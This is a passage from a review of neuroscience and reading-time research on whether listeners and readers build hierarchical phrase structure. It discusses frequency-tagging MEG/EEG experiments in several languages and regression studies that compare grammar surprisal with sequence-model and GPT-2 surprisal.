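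The verb–noun phrases produced a stronger response than the verb–adverb phrases in fixed order (p = 0.034), although both have one phrase per second and repeat word categories at the same rate. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the verb requiring the noun as its complement, whereas the adverb is optional. The difference could also be lexical, if verbs differ more from nouns than from adverbs. Zhao and colleagues consider this unlikely, but the experiment does not rule it out.

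Finally, they note that evoked power at the phrase rate was strongest towards the back of the head for noun pairs and towards the centre and front for phrases, as if the two had different sources. But the noun pairs had no significant peak in evoked power, so the noun-pair map may show mostly noise.

### Turkish sentences in reverse

Tezcan and colleagues include transitional probabilities in the lexical account, which they call the "lexical-statistics hypothesis." They tested it against a structure-building hypothesis by recording MEG from 30 Turkish speakers. Every word had two syllables and lasted 400 milliseconds, so two-word phrases came at 1.25 Hz and four-word sentences at 0.625 Hz. All the streams used the same syllables in different orders. To keep listeners attentive, the experimenters occasionally asked which word had come last.

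Turkish puts the verb at the end, as in *aç kadın kurabiyeleri yedi* ("hungry woman cookies ate"). Tezcan and colleagues chose Turkish because no category recurs at the phrase rate in the order adjective, noun, noun, verb. Lexical properties still predict power at that rate, however, because a property that only adjectives or only verbs have gives a phrase-rate power of 1, as in "red bird fly₁ fly₂". The design does make the predicted power higher at the sentence rate than at the phrase rate, because the nouns (0, 1, 1, 0) now contribute only at the sentence rate.

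The main conditions combine two word orders with two kinds of material:

| | Related words | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical order | Normal sentences | Nonsense sentences |
| Reversed order | Reversed sentences | Reversed nonsense |

Reversing all four words or reversing each pair leaves the predicted power unchanged. One further stream consisted of random syllables, and another consisted of the normal sentences' words shuffled within each group of four.

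The shuffled words are the best control so far for repeated categories. They have the same words as the reversed sentences, equally related in meaning and with about the same average surprisal, but no fixed order of categories. Phase coherence was higher for the reversed sentences at both the phrase and sentence rates (both p < 0.0001). At p = 0.0001, the bound on the likelihood ratio is about 400, which makes this far stronger evidence than the marginal peak for Mandarin noun pairs. The difference in power was significant at the phrase rate (p = 0.025) but not at the sentence rate (p = 0.995), which again suggests that repeated categories mainly affect the timing of the response.

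The reversed streams may still have contained some phrases, because Turkish word order is flexible. Reversing the example gives *yedi kurabiyeleri kadın aç*. *Kadın aç* can mean "the woman is hungry", and speakers sometimes put an object after its verb, as in *yedi kurabiyeleri*. If many of the reversed sequences contained such pairs, their peaks would partly reflect phrase structure.

Structure also mattered, because normal sentences produced higher phase coherence than their reversed versions at both rates (both p < 0.0001). Tezcan and colleagues confirmed that the lexical account predicts no such difference in a simulation that used word vectors from GPT-2, a language model. With nonsense sentences, grammatical order raised phase coherence at the phrase rate (p < 0.0001) but not significantly at the sentence rate (p = 0.39).

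Reversal also makes words harder to predict, so transitional probability could explain these differences. Tezcan and colleagues therefore rely on comparing nonsense sentences with reversed normal sentences, which had about the same average surprisal. Phase coherence was higher for the nonsense sentences at both the phrase rate (p < 0.0001) and the sentence rate (p = 0.023). The words in the reversed sentences were more related to each other, but this does not easily explain the result, because related words went with a stronger response in sentences with normal order.

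Equal averages do not rule out predictability as an explanation, though, because a peak depends on how a property varies from one position to the next. If surprisal runs 12, 8, 12, 8 bits in one stream and 10, 10, 10, 10 in another, both average 10, but only the first alternates at the phrase rate. Nonsense sentences could have such a pattern, since a listener who hears an adjective can expect a noun without being able to predict which one. To rule out this explanation, the experimenters would have to match surprisal at each position.

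The sentence-rate result for nonsense sentences suggests that meaning contributes to the response. In an EEG experiment with 25 listeners, Xie, Zhou and colleagues similarly concluded that slow brain activity follows syntax by way of meaning, and that a simulation based on GPT-2's surprisal only partly predicts the EEG results (*Low-frequency neural activity tracks syntactic information through semantic mediation*, 2025). These findings only partly support Martin and Doumas's prediction that the rhythm persists without a coherent meaning. The nonsense sentences did produce peaks at both rates, but the peaks were weaker in phase coherence, and the repeated order of word categories could account for those at the sentence rate.

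### A model with coupled oscillators

Tezcan and colleagues also offer a mechanism for the structural part of the response. Their model has four oscillators for the categories of the four words (with a natural rate of 2.5 Hz), two for phrases (1.25 Hz) and one for the sentence (0.625 Hz). Each word pushes its category's oscillator, which passes some of the motion to a phrase oscillator, which passes some to the sentence oscillator.

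The model responds to word order because the links have unequal strengths. If both words in a phrase have equally strong links to the phrase oscillator, the slow peaks almost disappear. If the second link is weaker, normal sentences produce larger peaks than reversed ones. If the second link is stronger, reversed sentences produce larger peaks, which contradicts the recordings. Tezcan and colleagues set the second link to 80% of the first because that value best reproduced the differences between conditions.

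For the nonsense sentences and their reversals, they then weakened all the links by 5% and changed the ratio to 82%, again to match the data. With these settings, the model fits better than the word-vector simulation, but this is weak support for hierarchy because the settings were chosen to match the results that the model was supposed to explain. The word-vector simulation had no setting that could have produced an effect of reversal. A fair test would keep the settings fixed and predict the results of a new experiment.

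The model has phrase and sentence units, yet it produces peaks at both slow rates for reversed sentences, because the word categories still drive the same oscillators in a regular order. A peak in a stream without grammatical phrases is therefore compatible with a brain that has mechanisms for processing phrases, as long as the words can activate them.

### The hybrid account

Zhao and colleagues propose a hybrid account, in which the brain follows both phrases and repeated word categories. It predicts a peak whenever either recurs at the phrase rate, and a larger peak when both do. The Turkish results fit this well, and the English results do too if the p-value of 0.82 belongs to the comparison between adjective–verb pairs and mixed phrases.

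Results from individual English listeners suggest roughly how the effects of phrases and repeated categories might combine. A phrase-rate peak was significant in 3 of 16 people for random words (19%), 7 of 20 for adjective–verb pairs (35%), 9 of 20 for mixed phrases (45%) and 14 of 20 for adjective–noun phrases (70%). If repeated categories add 16 percentage points to the random-word rate and phrases add 26, a stream with both should reach 61%, not far from the observed 70%. This estimate is rough because counts of significant results are a crude measure and the mixed phrases retained some word regularity.

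The main evidence against the hybrid account is the absence of peaks for reversed Mandarin pairs in Lo's experiment, since the account predicts peaks there from the repeated categories. The peaks may have been missing because isolated Mandarin syllables are hard to recognise. Turkish listeners could still identify the words in reversed sentences, because each word had two syllables and stayed intact. Zhao's listeners also heard isolated Mandarin syllables in the noun pairs, and their response was barely detectable. If this explanation is right, a category can contribute to a peak only when listeners recognise its words, and the missing peaks in Lo's experiment are weak evidence against a contribution from word categories.

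Chunking could explain the part of the peaks that the hybrid account attributes to word properties. A listener who notices that every fourth word is a verb may start to group the words in fours, and the peak would then reflect the groups instead of the verbs. The pilot runs in Mandarin suggest that people do this readily when a task encourages it. Listeners in the Turkish task had less reason to group words, since they were asked only for the last word, but they could still have done so. The four experiments therefore show that something besides grammatical phrases contributes to the peaks, but they don't establish that it is a direct response to word properties.

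The structural half has stronger support. Grammatical order increased the response in three languages and with both EEG and MEG, and most of the direct comparisons had p-values well below 0.05. These comparisons all set grammatical streams against ungrammatical ones, which listeners may find harder to follow or may stop trying to understand. Kalenkovich, Shestakova and Kazanina (2022), in *Frequency tagging of syntactic structure or lexical properties; a registered MEG study*, avoided this problem by comparing two grammatical constructions in Russian, and found no difference between them.

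## Does the response change when the words stay and the structure changes?

The most direct test of the lexical account is to keep the words the same and change only how they group into phrases. If that account is right, two streams with the same words in the same positions should produce the same peaks, so any difference must come from how listeners process the words.

### One suffix, two structures

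Kalenkovich and colleagues came close to this by using Russian case endings, the suffixes that mark a noun's role in the sentence. A pair of their sentences differs in one speech sound:

- **Genitive:** *povar Diny pechot bliny* ("Dina's cook is making pancakes") divides into two words plus two.
- **Dative:** *povar Dine pechot bliny* ("the cook is making pancakes for Dina") divides into one word plus three.

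Listeners can tell the structures apart at the second word, so neither type forces them to revise an earlier guess.

Every word had two syllables of 320 milliseconds each, so words came at 1.56 Hz, pairs of words at 0.78 Hz and sentences at 0.39 Hz. Both accounts predicted peaks at the word and sentence rates. The registered structural prediction was a larger peak at 0.78 Hz for the genitive, because only the genitive sentences have a phrase every two words. The lexical account predicted no such difference, though it does predict a peak at 0.78 Hz for both types, because a property that only the verb has takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0 across the four words of each sentence.

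The team checked the lexical prediction with Frank and Yang's simulation, using word vectors from about 13 billion words of Russian books. The two case forms of a noun have slightly different vectors, which changed the simulated word-rate peak, so the team scaled all peaks by that one. After scaling, the peak at 0.78 Hz was no larger for the genitive, and the one-sided p-value of 0.986 implies that it was slightly larger for the dative. The gap was only 0.05 on a scale where 1 means no peak and the word-rate peak is about 2.7, so the suffix could mask only a very small structural effect.

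The team recorded MEG from 40 people and analyzed 27. They excluded nine for reasons such as falling asleep or faulty recordings, and four who scored no better than chance on a memory test. Both sentence types produced clear peaks at all the expected rates, and the peaks at 0.78 Hz did not differ. The Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio from the odds formula, was 0.009. This means the data were about 112 times more probable if there was no difference than if the genitive peak was larger by roughly the amount the team expected.

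Listeners who missed the suffix would have heard no change in structure. To check for this, the team had played single sentences to 11 other people and asked questions such as who the pancakes were for. For the sentences used in the experiment, 88% of the answers were correct. Each question had two options, so people would get that score if they caught the suffix about 76% of the time and otherwise guessed. Missed suffixes may have weakened a difference in the response, but they are unlikely to have removed it.

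### Why this null result carries more weight than most

A null result is stronger evidence against a difference when the experiment was more likely to detect one. Suppose an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A non-significant result then has a probability of 0.5 if the difference is real and 0.95 if it is not, so it lowers the odds of a real difference from 1:1 to about 1:2. If the chance of detection is 95%, the same result lowers them to 1:19.

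Registration helps to show which case applies. In a registered report, the journal reviews and accepts the predictions and methods before the researchers know the results. Kalenkovich and colleagues therefore could not choose an analysis afterwards to make the difference disappear, or stop recording when the result suited them. They had recorded several people beforehand, but only to check the equipment, and had not compared the two sentence types.

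They planned to run the test at 20 participants, then add five at a time until the Bayes factor fell below 1/6 or rose above 20, or they reached 50 people. Because they recorded people in batches, they first ran it at 27. The result was far past the boundary, and the first 20 participants alone would have given a Bayes factor of about 1/93. The plan also required peaks at the sentence, word and syllable rates as proof that the recordings were good enough, and all three appeared.

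These safeguards have limits. The recordings could detect slow peaks, but the experiment had no condition in which structure was already known to change a peak, so it is less certain that they could detect an effect of structure. The Bayes factor is evidence against a difference of about the expected size, but weaker evidence against a much smaller one. Registering the prediction does not guarantee that it follows from the theory.

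### Does the structural account predict a difference?

Lo and colleagues, whose experiment with reversed Mandarin pairs favoured structure, replied that the prediction depends on how one analyses the sentences and how listeners parse them. The Russian team gave the dative sentence a flat verb phrase with three branches. Some linguists prefer a layered verb phrase, in which one verb phrase sits inside another. Lo and colleagues do not specify the layers for Russian, but in a simple version the two trees are:

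```
Flat verb phrase

               S
      _________|_________
     |                   |
     NP                  VP
     |          _________|_________
     |         |         |         |
     |         NP        V         NP
     |         |         |         |
   povar      Dine     pechot    bliny
   cook     for-Dina is-making pancakes

Layered verb phrase

              S
      ________|________
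     |                 |
     NP                VP
     |          _______|______
     |         |              |
     |         NP             VP
     |         |          ____|____
     |         |         |         |
     |         |         V         NP
     |         |         |         |
   povar      Dine     pechot    bliny
   cook     for-Dina is-making pancakes
```

In the layered tree, *pechot bliny* is a phrase, just as it is in the genitive sentence. But the first two words still don't form a phrase, so the tree alone does not make the two types equal. We also need a rule for what the brain signal responds to. The table applies three simple rules and counts only phrases of more than one word, including the sentence itself. Each cell gives the count at each of the four words, followed by the power that the position formula predicts at the two-word rate.

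| The signal follows | Genitive | Dative, flat | Dative, layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases that begin at each word | 2, 0, 1, 0 → 9 | 1, 1, 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 → 1 |
| Phrases that end at each word | 0, 1, 0, 2 → 9 | 0, 0, 0, 2 → 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3 → 9 |
| Items held in memory after each word | 1, 1, 2, 1 → 1 | 1, 2, 3, 1 → 1 | 1, 2, 3, 1 → 1 |

If the signal marks the beginnings of phrases, the genitive peak should be much larger with either tree, and the Russian result counts against this account. If it marks the ends, the peaks should be equal with the layered tree. The memory rule, the simple version of Ding's buffer model, predicts equal peaks with either tree. After *povar Dine pechot*, a listener who waits for complete phrases is holding three separate words in memory, because nothing can be joined until the listener hears *bliny*.

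A rule that explains the Russian result should also explain the 2016 Chinese sentences of one syllable plus three, which produced no significant 2 Hz peak. The rule based on phrase endings has trouble explaining them because it predicts one burst at the end of each sentence, and such a burst always has some power at 2 Hz. The memory rule can explain them if an unfinished three-syllable noun takes up a single place in memory, because the counts are then 1, 2, 2, 1 and the power at 2 Hz is zero.

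The memory rule also predicts a much larger peak at 0.39 Hz for the dative than for the genitive. The sentence-rate formula gives (1 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 1 for the genitive counts and (1 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 5 for the dative counts. Kalenkovich and colleagues plot the sentence-rate peaks for both types but report no test of the difference. Their recordings are public, so other researchers could test it.

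The factor of 112 therefore applies to one version of the structural account. Suppose that the account predicts a larger genitive peak with probability *q* and equal peaks otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then

0.009*q* + (1 − *q*)

With *q* = 0.9, even odds move to about 1:9 against the structural account, but with *q* = 0.5 they move only to about 1:2. However, an account that is compatible with either result in Russian also deserves less credit for the cases where the peaks did follow the phrases.

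### Silent prosody and the memory task

The Russian result does not strongly support the lexical account either. Kalenkovich and colleagues point out that the simulation predicts large peaks at multiples of the sentence rate, but these peaks are much fainter in the recordings. They also consider silent prosody. A listener who imagines a break in the middle of every four-word sentence would show the same peak at 0.78 Hz for both sentence types, as may have happened with the German sentences of Glushko and colleagues. They also cite a 2021 study by Tavano and colleagues, which likewise found no difference at the two-word rate between sentences divided into two plus two words and those divided into one plus three.

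The task may have encouraged shallow listening. After each trial of ten sentences, participants read two sentences and judged whether each had occurred in the trial. The false ones combined words from three different sentences, so participants only needed to remember which words had appeared together. When a reviewer raised this, Kalenkovich and colleagues replied that the task was about whole sentences and that the 2016 tasks mainly added a judgement of plausibility. But judging plausibility requires working out how the words relate, which the memory task did not, so the objection still has some force.

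### "The red vase" and "the vase is red"

In *Neural dynamics differentially encode phrases and sentences during spoken language comprehension*, Fan Bai, Antje Meyer and Andrea Martin compared Dutch phrases such as *de rode vaas* ("the red vase") with sentences such as *de vaas is rood* ("the vase is red"). Both have four syllables and nearly the same meaning. The team fitted each recording into one second and found no significant acoustic difference between the two types. Fifteen people heard the phrases and sentences one at a time while EEG measured their brain activity.

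Below 8 Hz, phase coherence was higher for sentences than for phrases (p < 0.0001). This matches the prediction of time-based binding, in which a sentence activates more units than a phrase. Sentences also produced stronger phase connections between electrodes below about 2 Hz (p < 0.01). That effect appeared 1.8 to 2.6 seconds after the speech began, when listeners were already in silence, so it may reflect remembering the words or preparing for the task.

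The words are less closely matched than the sounds. The sentence has four words and the phrase has three, only the sentence contains *is*, and only the phrase has the ending *-e* on the adjective. The noun and the adjective also swap places, which changes how predictable each one is. A difference in the response could therefore come from the words rather than the structure. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such words and endings probably can't be fully separated from syntax in languages like Dutch and English. Listeners also had a reason to classify what they heard, because on a third of the trials they had to report whether it was a phrase or a sentence.

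The study also has a null result at 1 Hz, but it is much weaker evidence than the Russian one. As a side check, Bai and colleagues joined the responses to separate recordings into artificial 15-second stretches. Phrases and sentences both produced a 1 Hz peak, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.53). They interpreted the peak as a sign of syntactic integration. But joining one-second pieces creates a 1 Hz rhythm from anything that recurs in each piece, including the brain's response to the onset of sound. If that response is large, it could easily hide a small effect of structure.

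### Sentences with two readings

An ambiguous sentence can have two structures with the same words and even the same suffixes. Lena Henke, Burkhard Maess and Lars Meyer used such sentences in *How Low-Frequency Neural Activity Structures Language in Time* (2026). In a German sentence meaning "Ms Gross called the nurse of the pensioner who always joked", either the nurse or the pensioner may have joked. A listener who inserts a boundary after "pensioner" should tend to choose the nurse, while one who groups the last words with "pensioner" should choose the pensioner.

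Henke and colleagues varied the length of the main clause, the part before "who", from about 2.1 to 3.8 seconds. They used longer words and kept the number of words and the structure the same. They did not compare the two readings of the same words. They hypothesized that the brain can group speech only within a limited time, so longer clauses should make a boundary more likely.

In MEG recordings from 40 listeners, phase coherence below 4 Hz just after the main clause increased with the clause's length, in one cluster of sensors on the left (p = 0.012) and one on the right (p = 0.014). Acoustic cues to a boundary did not increase with length. But the listeners' answers about who had joked did not change with length (p = 0.6), so there is little sign that the stronger response accompanied a different grouping of the words.

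Phase coherence combined with working memory did predict the answers (p = 0.02). When coherence was higher, people with a good working memory chose the nurse more often, as predicted, but the others chose the pensioner more often. Henke and colleagues suggest that this second group had already inserted a boundary earlier in the sentence, but they would need to test this separately.

The effect of length could also come from attention, growing memory load or the expectation that a boundary must come soon. Longer words also tend to be rarer, so lexical properties probably changed along with duration. Even if the response marks a boundary, Henke and colleagues say they cannot tell silent prosody from syntax, because prosodic and syntactic boundaries coincide in these sentences.

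Sorting the trials by the listener's answer would turn this into a test with identical words. But most listeners seemed to have a fixed preference for one reading, which would leave few trials with the other. The listener also answers after the sentence, and the question itself may prompt them to choose a reading.

### The same words in two contexts

A preceding context can settle the grouping without a question or a change of suffix. Take the invented stream "children play games help", repeated without pauses. Depending on how it starts, a listener may hear statements or commands:

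```
Statements:  [children  play] [games  help] [children  play] [games  help]
Commands:     children [play  games] [help  children] [play  games] help
```

A response that depends only on the words is the same in both contexts, so subtracting one recording from the other removes it. A response to the sentences starts one word later in the second context. That delay is half a cycle at the sentence rate here, so subtraction doubles the response's strength at that rate.

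In *Low-frequency Cortical Activity Reflects Context-dependent Parsing of Word Sequences*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to MEG recordings. The responses to the same words in two contexts differed by a slow signal that precisely followed the sentences. This signal was strongest in the superior temporal gyrus, where Ding and colleagues had also found responses to phrases and sentences. The words' predictability and syntactic properties explained part of the response within each context but not the difference between contexts.

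This result is a serious problem for Frank and Yang's simulation, in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. The conference abstract gives no sample size or statistics and does not describe the sequences in detail, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is.

Under a more flexible lexical account, the response to a word could vary with its context. There is independent evidence of such variation. *Delta-band neural responses to individual words are modulated by sentence processing* analyzed MEG recordings from 102 people and found that slow responses to words differed between sentences and word lists, beyond the effects of surprisal and of uncertainty about the next word. But such an account has to specify what about the sentence changes the response, and phrase structure is an obvious candidate.

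Predictability also remains a possible explanation. In the invented stream, "play" completes a statement in one context and begins a command in the other, so listeners have different reasons to expect it. Chen and colleagues corrected for predictability, but the success of that correction depends on how accurately they estimated what listeners expect.

Silent prosody, or any other kind of grouping, would shift along with the sentences. Jin and colleagues had already used a taught rule to change how listeners grouped the same pattern of nouns, and the response changed too. Chen's listeners were grouping words into real sentences, which normally takes grammar. But if all the sentences had the same length, a listener could use grammar to find the first boundary and then count words. Varying the sentence length would prevent this.

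## Does hierarchical structure predict reading times beyond word statistics?

People slow down at words that are hard to process, so reading times can show whether they use sentence structure. Participants can read a newspaper rather than process an artificial stream of four-word sentences, and researchers then use regression to separate the effects of structure from those of word statistics.

### How the test works

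A typical regression predicts the time that a reader spends on a word:

time = b₀ + b₁ · length + b₂ · log frequency + b₃ · S_seq + b₄ · S_gram + reader + word + error

S_seq is the word's surprisal under a model that treats the sentence as a sequence, and S_gram is its surprisal under a phrase-structure grammar. The reader and word terms allow for slow readers and for words that take unusually long to read.

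A phrase-structure grammar is a set of rules such as "a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase". In the versions used here, each rule has a probability, and a tree's probability is the product of its rules' probabilities. A word's surprisal depends on how much the word reduces the total probability of all the trees that fit the sentence so far. If the total falls from 0.008 to 0.002, the word had a probability of 1/4 and its surprisal is 2 bits. Readers who build phrases should form similar expectations and slow down where S_gram is high.

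The researcher fits the regression without S_gram and then with it, and compares the log-likelihoods, which measure how well each version fits:

D = 2 × (log-likelihood with S_gram − log-likelihood without)

If S_gram is useless, D exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The following values come from van Schijndel and Schuler (2015), in *Hierarchic syntax improves reading time prediction*:

| Regression | Log-likelihood |
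|---|---|
| Without grammar surprisal | −1,261,488 |
| With grammar surprisal | −1,261,481 |

Here D = 2 × 7 = 14, which would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tries.

### No gain from phrase-structure grammars

The best-known negative result is *Insensitivity of the Human Sentence-Processing System to Hierarchical Structure* (2011), by Frank and Bod. They compared three kinds of model:

- **Eight phrase-structure grammars**, which differed in how much of the surrounding tree affected the probability of a rule.
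- **Seven Markov models**, which are N-gram models that look back one, two or three items.
- **Six echo state networks**, which are neural networks that carry a memory of earlier items forward. Only their output connections learn, so training can't reshape the memory to represent phrases.

All the models learned from 49,208 *Wall Street Journal* sentences in which a part-of-speech label replaced each word, so their surprisal values measured how unexpected a word's part of speech was, not how unexpected the word itself was.

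Frank and Bod took their reading times from the Dundee corpus, which contains eye-tracking recordings of 10 people reading British newspaper editorials. After removing skipped words and other problem cases, they had 191,380 measurements. Their main measure was first-pass time, the time the eyes spend on a word before moving to any other word.

Surprisal from every model, including the grammars, improved on a regression of reading times with word-level predictors such as length and frequency. The decisive test compared the best grammar with the best network. Adding the network's surprisal to a regression that already included the grammar's significantly improved the fit (D = 7.56, p < 0.006). Adding the grammar's surprisal to one that included the network's did not (D = 0.95, p > 0.3), even though the grammars were better at predicting the text.

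Frank and Bod's conclusion is narrower than their title suggests. They argue that hierarchical structure does not noticeably affect what readers expect next, but accept that it may matter in specific constructions, such as "either … or".

Even the narrower conclusion depends on how often the models disagreed. Both learned from the same sequences of categories, so their surprisal values were probably very similar, and the test could detect structure only where they differed. Newspaper editorials contain few such places because writers and editors try to make them easy to read, and because most related words in ordinary text are close together, where a sequence model does well.

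### Do people need hierarchy to use language?

In *How Hierarchical is Language Use?*, Frank, Bod and Christiansen (2012) used this result to question more generally whether people rely on hierarchical structure when they speak and listen. They accept that hierarchy is central to descriptions of language, but argue that sequential structure already explains a good deal of behaviour and brain activity, and that a simpler mechanism would fit better with the gradual evolution of language from animal communication.

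They sketch a model in which people store common groups of words and combine them in order. In an example from a University of Amsterdam summary, *Language use simpler than presumed* (2012), "bread and water" can be a stored group, but "water and bread" probably cannot.

However, stored groups are weak evidence against hierarchy. A listener who recognises "bread and water" as a unit still has to connect it to the rest of "the prisoner lived on bread and water". If the listener puts that unit inside a larger one, the result is hierarchical. The two views differ only if people connect the groups without nesting them.

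The experimental evidence is divided. Frank and Bod support the sequential view by citing studies in which people read common word sequences faster and speakers' subject-verb agreement errors depended on word order rather than hierarchy. *Structure leads and dominates comprehension in naturalistic reading* (Wang, Wu and Li, 2025) cites other studies in which readers' sensitivity to agreement errors followed hierarchical relations.

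Recent work has not settled the matter either. In January 2026, Yngwie Nielsen and Christiansen published evidence that people mentally represent word sequences that are not constituents. Christiansen told SciTechDaily that flatter structure might even explain language use in general. By contrast, Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* describes a 2025 experiment in which people had to infer which words to delete from a sentence and tended to delete whole constituents. These findings are compatible, because a person could store some sequences that cross phrase boundaries and still build phrases.

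### Better grammars and stronger word statistics

Fossum and Levy (2012) gave the first detailed reply to the 2011 result in *Sequential vs. Hierarchical Syntactic Models of Human Incremental Sentence Processing*. They reanalysed the same reading times and found a weakness in the baseline. The baseline included the probability of each word given the previous one, but those probabilities seemed to come mostly from the Dundee corpus itself, which has only about 50,000 words, far too few to show how often most word pairs occur in English.

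When Fossum and Levy added word and word-pair probabilities from three larger collections of text, the differences between the sequential models and the grammars disappeared. The network's earlier advantage was therefore not good evidence that readers prefer sequences, though equal performance doesn't suggest that they use hierarchy either.

Fossum and Levy also let the grammars use actual words instead of only categories. The best of these grammars improved on the best network by D = 23.45, while the network improved on the grammar by only 4.50. This seems to reverse the 2011 result, but the grammar had information about words and the network did not, so some or all of the grammar's advantage could come from the words. They planned to give the sequential models words as well, which would have made the comparison fair.

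Van Schijndel and Schuler strengthened the baseline much further. They estimated each word's probability from the four words before it, using 2.96 billion words of news text. They also corrected for skipped words with a cumulative measure, which adds up the log probabilities of all the words since the last fixation. If a reader of "the red apple that the girl ate" jumps from "red" to "girl", the usual baseline includes the probability of "girl" after "the" but omits the probabilities of "apple", "that" and "the", which the reader must also have taken in.

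Grammar surprisal still improved the fit, as in the worked comparison above. That comparison used go-past time, which includes any rereading before the eyes move further into the text. First-pass time gave a similar result. But when van Schijndel and Schuler summed grammar surprisal over the skipped words in the same way, it no longer improved the fit. They suggest that grammar surprisal had helped in earlier studies because it was a proxy for word statistics missing from the baseline.

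The remaining effect is small. In a regression with surprisal from two grammars, a one-standard-deviation increase in either surprisal measure was associated with about 4 to 5 milliseconds more first-pass reading time, compared with about 26 milliseconds for word length.

Van Schijndel and Schuler argue that the two grammars help to rule out a sequential explanation. One grammar leaves out links between distant words and the other keeps them, yet adding either one improved the fit even when the other was already included. They reason that one grammar should have been enough if the effect came only from sequences of categories. This does not follow if both grammars are imperfect, because two imperfect measures of the same thing, such as two inaccurate thermometers, can predict it better together than either can alone.

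Their baseline also contained sequences of words but not sequences of parts of speech, which Frank and Bod's network was based on. The study is good evidence that readers use something beyond five-word statistics, but weaker evidence that they use phrase structure, because a model of part-of-speech sequences might explain the same reading times.

### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

A weak baseline gives structure credit for the effects of words. Suppose that structure has no effect at all, but that some lexical property missing from the regression slows readers by 10 milliseconds per standard deviation. If this property has a correlation of 0.4 with the structural measure, then in the simplest case the regression attributes

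0.4 × 10 = 4 milliseconds

to structure. This is about the size of the grammar effects that van Schijndel and Schuler found, so even a moderate gap in the baseline could matter.

The obvious remedy is to use surprisal from a neural language model, which takes far more context into account. But surprisal can itself contain syntax, as the toy grammar showed. Suppose that a word's surprisal is the sum of a lexical part *L* and a structural part *H*, and that each costs the reader 4 milliseconds per bit:

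time = 4*L* + 4*H* = 4 × surprisal + 0 × *H*

Adding *H* to the regression improves nothing, even though structure causes part of the slowdown. If *H* costs 6 milliseconds per bit instead, then

time = 4*L* + 6*H* = 4 × surprisal + 2*H*

and the regression finds only the 2 extra milliseconds. With a neural baseline, the coefficient for structure therefore measures any cost beyond its effect on expectations.

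A neural baseline can also fail to control fully for lexical effects. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) reports that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, but that larger models within a family fit worse. One likely reason is that large models predict words better than people do, so they assign low surprisal to some words that people find hard. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that adding word frequency and word-pair statistics to neural surprisal improves the fit to reading times more as the models improve. Controlling only for a large model's surprisal may therefore remove some effects of syntax while leaving some effects of word frequency.

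Including frequency and word-sequence statistics alongside neural surprisal helps with the second problem but not the first. Researchers can at least report the structural effect with and without the neural predictor. The estimate may be too low with the predictor and too high without it, so a large gap between the two means the regression can't determine how much structure contributes.

### The same distance with different structures

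Controlled sentences avoid part of this problem. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, had 475 people read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key for each new word. They measured the time spent on the main verb, here "leaves":

| Beginning of the sentence | Words between subject and verb | Mean time on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The violinist leaves | 0 | 490 ms |
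| The violinist in the large orchestra leaves | 4 | 512 ms |
| The violinist that followed the conductor leaves | 4 | 539 ms |
| The violinist that the conductor followed leaves | 4 | 583 ms |

The last two rows contain the same words in a different order, with the same distance between subject and verb, so distance alone can't explain the 44-millisecond difference, and neither can word frequency or length. A sequential explanation remains possible because "leaves" follows a noun in one sentence and a verb in the other, and two verbs in a row are unusual. The reader may also still be processing "followed", which is hard to read in that position.

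A five-word sequence model did not explain the slowdown. At the main verb, its surprisal explained almost nothing beyond word length and frequency (D = 0.02). But this model predicted specific words, and one that predicted categories might do better.

However, readers were faster in longer sentences with two relative clauses and nine words before the verb than in sentences with one relative clause (504 and 553 milliseconds, compared with 539 and 583). This contradicts the idea that each level of nesting adds to the memory burden. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers may have adapted to the construction by the second clause. The verb also comes later in these sentences, and people tend to speed up as they read on, as the Dundee readers did.

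The same data show how much the choice of baseline matters. At the main verb, adding the distance between subject and verb to a regression gave these improvements:

| Surprisal already in the regression | D for adding distance |
|---|---|
| Five-word sequence model | 20.5 |
| GPT-2 Small | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.0 |

Some of the drop may occur because GPT-2 captures word statistics that a five-word window misses. But the neural models' surprisal also followed the same order as the three kinds of four-word insertion in the reading times, so it evidently contains some information related to structure. (Whether the models represent phrases is a separate question, and later tests remove the word cues to find out.)

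One way to limit the problem is to use other text to estimate how much each bit of surprisal slows readers. Nusbaumer and colleagues made this estimate from a collection of stories and used it to predict the slowdown for their own sentences. Inserting "that the conductor followed" slowed readers by 93 milliseconds, but none of the four models tested predicted a slowdown of more than 2 milliseconds. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to garden-path sentences, which first lead readers to the wrong structure, and uses a neural model that builds phrases as it predicts words. Suhas Arehalli and colleagues had found in 2022 that even surprisal about syntax underestimates how much such sentences slow people down.

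These shortfalls suggest that structure slows readers in ways that expectation doesn't capture, such as when they have to hold a subject in memory or revise a wrong analysis. Frank and Bod's test could not have detected such delays, because it measured structure only through the expectations that a grammar produces.

### Where readers look next

Wang and colleagues asked how structure affects the path readers' eyes take rather than the time they spend on each word. They used data from the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, which contains eye movements and EEG recorded from 12 people as they read 400 sentences from film reviews.

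For each sentence, they counted the changes needed to turn the printed order of the words into the order in which people looked at them. They then predicted this number from properties of the sentence. The coefficients below are standardised, so they are directly comparable:

| Predictor | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Syntactic depth (most links between any word and the main word of the sentence) | 0.40 |
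| Familiarity of the words | 0.37 |
| Average surprisal from GPT-2 | 0.19 |

Together the three explained 61% of the variance. Wang and colleagues conclude that structure dominates the reading path, but depth and familiarity predict it almost equally well, and the analysis left out sentence length. Longer sentences can have deeper trees, and they give readers more chances to skip or go back. If readers departed from the printed order once every five words regardless of structure, a 10-word sentence would have two departures and a 30-word sentence six, so depth would predict the reading path without influencing it.

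In a second analysis, Wang and colleagues classified words as central if they were at most one link from the main word. Moves from one central word to another made up 22% of eye movements, compared with 17% of the steps from one word to the next in the printed text. The difference remained when they removed backward movements.

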